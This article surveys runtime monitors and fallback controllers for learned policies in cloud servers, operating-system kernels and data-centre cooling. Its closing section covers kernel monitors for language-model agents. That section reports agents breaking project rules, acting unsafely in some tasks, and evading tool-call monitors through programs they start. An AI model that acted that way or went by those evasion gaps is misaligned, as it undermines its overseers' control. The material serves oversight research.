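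A possible next step is shadow deployment, in which a new policy receives live measurements while the old controller continues to run the network. This would show how often a shield would intervene, whether it responds in time and how accurately it predicts the effects of the old controller's actions. But Lu and colleagues point out that a shadow test can't show what would have happened if the network had carried out the new policy's actions. So it can't show whether an action the shield blocked would have caused harm.

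Live networks also run several control programs at once. If one program tilts an antenna down while another reduces the power of a neighbouring cell, each program's shield could allow its change, but the two changes together might leave a gap in coverage. Lu and colleagues describe one project that tests conflicting power settings on a digital twin, a continually updated simulation of the network, before applying them. Such tests can reveal a conflict only if the twin models both programs' effects accurately.

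## Cloud machines, operating systems and cooling plants: monitors on real hardware

On a real machine, a sensor can return nonsense, a busy processor can delay the policy's answer, and the policy's program can crash. A monitor has to handle these faults as well as the policy's bad decisions. Researchers have studied such monitors in laboratory tests on servers and in months-long trials in working buildings, and Google has used one in the routine running of its data centres.

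### Three learning programs on a cloud server

Servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud run small management programs alongside the virtual machines that customers rent. In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 kinds of these programs and estimated that about 35 percent could benefit from learning on the server. Some decisions depend on forecasts of only the next 25 milliseconds, so an answer from a central model would arrive too late. At the time, none of the programs in production learned on the server.

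SOL, short for Safe On-node Learning, splits each program into a model, which collects data and makes predictions, and an actuator, which acts on them. The developer must supply checks at three points:

- **Data.** SOL discards impossible readings before the model can learn from them.
- **Model.** SOL regularly tests the model's accuracy. If it is poor, the actuator receives a cautious default instead of the model's prediction, but the model keeps running and learning so that it can recover.
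- **Outcome.** A separate check looks for harm to customers or wasted resources, whatever the model predicts. If it finds any, the actuator undoes its changes and pauses.

Every prediction also has an expiry time. The model and the actuator run separately, so if the model stalls, the actuator can still take a safe action.

Wang and colleagues built three learning programs with SOL. SmartOverclock uses reinforcement learning to raise the processor's speed when a customer's work would benefit. SmartHarvest predicts how many processor cores a customer will need and lends out the rest. SmartMemory learns how often to check which data are in use, so that rarely used data can go to slower, cheaper memory.

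SmartHarvest's data check keeps the model from underestimating a customer's demand. Suppose a customer has rented eight cores, the program has lent out three, and the customer is using all of the other five. The customer needs at least five cores but may need eight. If the model records a demand of five, the program will keep lending out three, so SOL discards the reading.

SmartOverclock's outcome check measures the share of processor cycles that do useful work. It restores normal speed if the 90th percentile of this share over the last 100 seconds is too low, which means the share must have been low for at least 90 of those seconds. A busy machine that falls idle stays eligible for overclocking for about another 90 seconds, while an idle one becomes eligible again after about 10 seconds of work. The check wastes some power to avoid slowing customers down.

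The researchers then introduced faults on purpose:

| Program and fault | Without the relevant checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock always picks the top speed | Power use up 268% | Up 18% |
| SmartOverclock's prediction is 30 seconds late | Power use up 36% | Up 3% |
| SmartHarvest learns from periods of full use | Slow responses up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |
| SmartMemory's workload changes too fast to learn | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

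The 268 percent figure comes from a workload that spends its time waiting for the disk and gains nothing from a faster processor. "Slow responses" means the 99th percentile of response time.

SmartMemory's service-level objective (SLO) was to serve at least 80 percent of memory accesses from fast memory. The outcome check alone soon corrected isolated violations. When the model stayed wrong for a long time, however, that check took several minutes to end the violation because it moved only a limited amount of data back at a time. Adding the model check kept the bad predictions from taking effect. Like the load balancer's training wheels, an outcome check reacts only after performance has suffered, so an earlier check is worth having.

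These were laboratory tests on one real server, and the researchers chose the faults to match the checks. The tests therefore can't show how often such faults occur in a cloud with millions of servers, or what happens when an unanticipated fault occurs.

### Guardrails for the operating system

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It shares out the processor, memory and disks, so a bad decision there can slow or stop every program on the machine. Saxena and colleagues summed up kernel developers' attitude to machine learning as "Keep Your Damn Models Out of My Kernel!" in the slides for a 2025 workshop talk.

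The accompanying paper by Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, proposes a framework called Guardrails for the OS. A developer specifies a property, when to check it, and what to do if it fails. The check can run at fixed intervals or whenever the kernel calls a particular function. A compiler turns this specification into a monitor inside the kernel, either a kernel module or an eBPF program. eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs in the kernel after an automatic safety check.

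The framework covers six kinds of property:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | Request sizes stay within the range seen in training |
| Similar inputs give similar outputs | Measurement noise doesn't cause a large change in sending rate |
| Outputs are legal | The policy doesn't allocate more memory than is available |
| Decisions are good enough | A learned cache does better than removing items at random |
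| The policy is worth its cost | It saves more time than it takes to run |
| The system is fair and keeps working | No ready task waits more than 100 milliseconds |

If a property fails, the monitor can take one or more of four actions: report the failure, replace the policy with a trusted one, request retraining, or lower the priority of some tasks or end them. Retraining happens offline, so it doesn't fix the current problem, and a malicious program might trigger it repeatedly.

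Only some of these monitors could act as shields. A monitor can check whether an output is legal before the kernel uses it, but it can measure fairness or average performance only over many decisions. Most of the framework is therefore closer to Simplex.

Saxena and colleagues criticise both SOL and shielding. SOL ties its checks to one learning program, which makes it hard to state a goal that depends on several, such as fairness. It also leaves developers to write the code that judges performance. Shielding often needs a model of the system, which is difficult to build for an operating system. Because the model will only be approximate, the real system still needs monitoring. These points are fair, but someone also has to choose a guardrail's limits. The researchers suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system runs.

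### Switching off a disk predictor

The paper's one worked example is LinnOS, a neural network that predicts whether a flash drive will answer a request quickly. If the prediction is "slow", the storage system sends the request to another drive that holds a copy of the data. If the network wrongly predicts "fast", the request goes to a slow drive and waits.

The guardrail checks once a second what share of requests went to a slow drive by mistake. If the share exceeds 5 percent, the guardrail turns off LinnOS's neural network and the system returns to its default behaviour. In a research demonstration, the average response time dropped after the network was turned off, while LinnOS without a guardrail stayed slower.

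The printed rule turns the network off but never back on. Once the network is off, the system stops collecting evidence of whether the network has recovered, unless it keeps making predictions in the background. SOL handles this better because it keeps testing a failed model while ignoring its output.

### When monitors trigger one another

Saxena and colleagues warn that several guardrails can form a loop in which fixing one violation causes another. Suppose one guardrail lowers the priority of a backup job whenever web requests take more than 20 milliseconds, and another restores the job's priority once it has waited 100 milliseconds. On an overloaded machine, each correction triggers the other. The machine may switch the job's priority back and forth several times a second and meet neither target.

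A gap between the "on" and "off" thresholds, like the one in the load balancer, slows the switching but doesn't remove the conflict. Ranking the goals would at least determine which one to satisfy when they conflict, as in aircraft that handle the most urgent danger first. The paper leaves the problem for future work.

Operating systems have this difficulty even without learning. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article by a research project that includes the guardrails work, gives an example from Linux. One part of the kernel saves memory by merging identical pages, while another is meant to keep each page near the processor that uses it. The first part doesn't account for the second, so it may put a merged page too far from a processor that uses it. The article still lists in-kernel monitors as a research direction. The later results it describes for avoiding bad decisions, including Canopy, mostly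 concern certification in advance, so the LinnOS demonstration remains the main published test of the guardrails.

Standard Linux already includes a simpler monitor with a fallback. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* describes how to replace the scheduler, which decides which task runs next, without restarting the machine. The kernel restores its default scheduler if the replacement causes an error or leaves a ready task waiting too long. An operator can also restore it with a key combination.

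*sched_ext* (Heo and Vernet, 2022) uses a watchdog to detect stalled tasks. The kernel records when each task becomes ready to run, and the watchdog regularly looks for any that have waited too long. The watchdog could also get stuck, so the kernel's regular timer routine checks on it and removes the new scheduler if the watchdog has stopped.

This protection applies whether a person or a learning program wrote the scheduler. It is narrow, though, because a scheduler that makes every program 30 percent slower will pass if it leaves no task waiting too long.

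### Automatic cooling in Google's data centres

Cooling plants suit monitors well because most temperatures change over minutes and a rule-based controller is usually available to take over. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used in several data centres. An earlier version, from 2016, only gave recommendations. Operators found that carrying them out took too much effort and asked whether the system could act by itself.

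Every five minutes, the new system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system rejects actions that would break the operators' limits or whose predicted effects are too uncertain. The data centre's local controller then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

If the system still breaks a limit, it automatically falls back to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the ordinary rules at any time, and the changeover is gradual to avoid a shock to the equipment.

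When the system launched, the plants used about 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than before. Nine months later the reduction was about 30 percent. Google had kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Because the comparison is with past performance, it can't separate the system's effect from other changes over the same period.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public description could also fit a conventional predictive controller. But DeepMind's later paper on commercial buildings describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The safety checks work the same way for either kind of controller.

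### Two commercial buildings, on alternate days

That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), provides a better measurement and far more detail. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a building controls supplier, to run two three-month trials, one at a university and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

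BCOOLER, the learning program, alternated days with Trane's rule-based controller. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building. The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand.

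BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its own actions, such as the permitted range for a temperature setting. It could guarantee these by never proposing an action outside them. Another 24 limits applied to the plant's measurements, such as the actual water temperature, and BCOOLER had to forecast those measurements to keep them within the limits.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each one over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER discarded a combination if

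average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions > limit.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) and the networks predict an average of 44.6°F. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the sum is 44.9 and the action passes. If it is 0.5, the sum is 45.1 and BCOOLER discards the action. It usually chose the remaining action with the best energy forecast, and in 5 percent of cases it tried a promising but less certain one, so it explored only among actions predicted to stay within the limits.

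This method didn't suit one decision, which was how many chillers (the machines that cool the water) to run. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a 15-minute forecast couldn't show whether the building would need it later. Any shield with too short a horizon has this weakness. The engineers moved the decision from the neural networks to a set of written rules.

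Control returned automatically to Trane's controller if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by too much or found no acceptable action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, after which Trane had to switch it back on.

### Problems that appeared only in operation

The live trials exposed errors in the limits. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every rule in advance. At some steps BCOOLER produced no action, which the engineers traced to limits that contradicted each other. In other cases BCOOLER's limits ruled out sensible actions that Trane's controller took. Some measurement limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Testing in a simulator with the same written limits might have revealed the contradictions, but it couldn't have shown which limits the building needed.

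Another problem was that the neural networks at first ignored the actions. The old controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks could predict the plant's behaviour accurately from its state alone. Their average error was low, but they were useless for choosing between actions. They would also have been useless in a shield, because they would have predicted the same outcome for safe and unsafe actions.

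Luo and colleagues found this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then restricted the networks' inputs and trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

Sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the main pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F in the pipe. This saved energy and met the limit, which applied to the pipe's thermometer. But if that thermometer had been the faulty one, the monitor would have enforced the wrong temperature.

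### Later trials, and what operators leave out

More recently, in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on existing records, which avoids exploratory mistakes in the plant. In 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, the policy also reduced cooling energy, by 14 to 21 percent, with no recorded violation of the safety or operating limits. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about one violation every four weeks.

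Meta also trains its policy offline in a simulator, because learning on the live plant could cause unsafe temperatures or interrupt services (*simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024).

In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test each policy in a digital twin of the data centre and have experts review the result before the policy goes into use. In trials on a real cooling system, this approach saved up to 4.09 percent without breaking service agreements. The savings in these studies aren't directly comparable, because the plants and the controllers they replaced were different.

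*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a longer path to production, in which the policy and its guardrails are developed in a simulator, tested with real hardware, run in shadow mode on live data, and introduced gradually. This is still a plan, and the benchmark covers the first stage.

Zhang and colleagues say the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres is still at an early stage. They cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024. Respondents had become more aware that AI can add new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to explain.

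Luo and colleagues describe why control of the plant was switched from BCOOLER to the ordinary controller, but not how often. BCOOLER acted every five minutes, so it made 288 decisions a day and up to about 13,000 in each trial. Gamble and Gao don't report how often Google's system was overridden either. Without these counts, an operator can't judge whether the monitor was a rare last resort or whether the ordinary controller ran the plant for much of the time.

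Published reports leave out near misses too. A temperature that came within half a degree of its limit 50 times would be a useful warning, even if it never crossed the limit. Companies also have little reason to write about a controller they abandoned after a month. The available trials therefore probably make such systems look more reliable than they are. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, points out that researchers often report how accurate a forecast is without measuring how much energy it saves.

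### Where a monitor must sit

A cooling program can affect the plant only through a short list of settings, all of which pass through the building's control system, so a check there covers every action. Language-model agents, which use a language model to run commands and edit files on a computer, have many more ways to act. The software around the model can inspect each tool call (a request to use a tool), but one call may start a program that takes many other actions.

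In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first examined what people ask such agents to do. They collected the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and split them into 2,116 statements. About 64 percent were rules that required, forbade or set conditions on an action. Of these rules, 83 percent concerned something a computer can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. The rest concerned things like reasoning or tone.

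For 16 percent of the policies, a monitor must store information about earlier events. One example is "run the tests before committing", where committing means recording a change in the project's history. The monitor must track whether the tests have passed since the last edit, just as the water tank's shield must track when the valve last moved. Most of the observable policies also left out details that somebody must specify before a monitor can enforce them, such as which command runs the tests.

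In ActPlane, a language model reads the project and translates each policy into a precise rule, which a monitor in the kernel enforces. The kernel handles every file access, new program and network connection, so the monitor can observe effects that a check on tool calls misses. An agent can add rules for itself but can't remove or weaken those loaded before it started.

Zheng and colleagues compared five monitors on 190 recorded tasks, 114 of which contained a violation. For those 114, a result counted as correct only if the agent then complied with the rule.

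| Monitor | Correct overall | Violations put right (of 114) | Compliant tasks disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns applied to tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Data-flow tracking between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| Kernel monitor without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| Kernel monitor with explanations | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

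The monitors did about equally well when the tool call itself broke the rule. They differed on indirect violations, where a program started by the call broke it. The three tool-call monitors missed nearly all the best-hidden cases.

Placement explains only part of the final score. Both kernel monitors detected more than 75 percent of violations, compared with 34 to 40 percent for those at the tool-call level. But the agent went on to comply after only 31.4 percent of detections when it received no explanation, compared with 97.7 percent when it received a message about which rule it had broken and how to comply. A shield can change a motor's command without explanation, but a language model that receives only an error may try another forbidden action.

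Explanations may also have a drawback, since an agent may be more likely to abandon permitted work when it receives a clear but mistaken warning. The monitor that gave explanations disrupted 18 compliant tasks, while the silent one disrupted only one. In 17 of the 18 cases, the cause was a translated rule that was too broad.

The kernel can't observe everything either. In a separate test of 361 workplace and personal tasks, agents behaved unsafely in 106 without the monitor. The monitor stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of those tasks and missed it in 28. The missed cases included harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside another service that the monitor didn't cover. The monitor also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

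The kernel can't always prevent an event that it can observe. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents BPFence, a tool that separates the events a monitor can block from those it can only observe.

In ActPlane, whoever writes a rule chooses whether the monitor blocks a forbidden operation in advance or ends the offending program afterwards. A rule against deleting files has to block the operation, because ending the program would not bring a deleted file back. Linux's runtime-verification system, part of the kernel since version 6.0, checks events against hand-drawn state machines. It responds to a violation by logging a message or halting the whole machine.

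ActPlane added 1.9 percent to the running time of a replayed agent session and at most 8.4 percent to that of a much heavier workload. All of these were laboratory tests. Kernel monitors that enforce fixed access rules have been deployed much more widely. *USEC* (2026) describes one that was running on more than eight million business computers by early 2025, though it was built for ordinary computer security, not to control learned policies.
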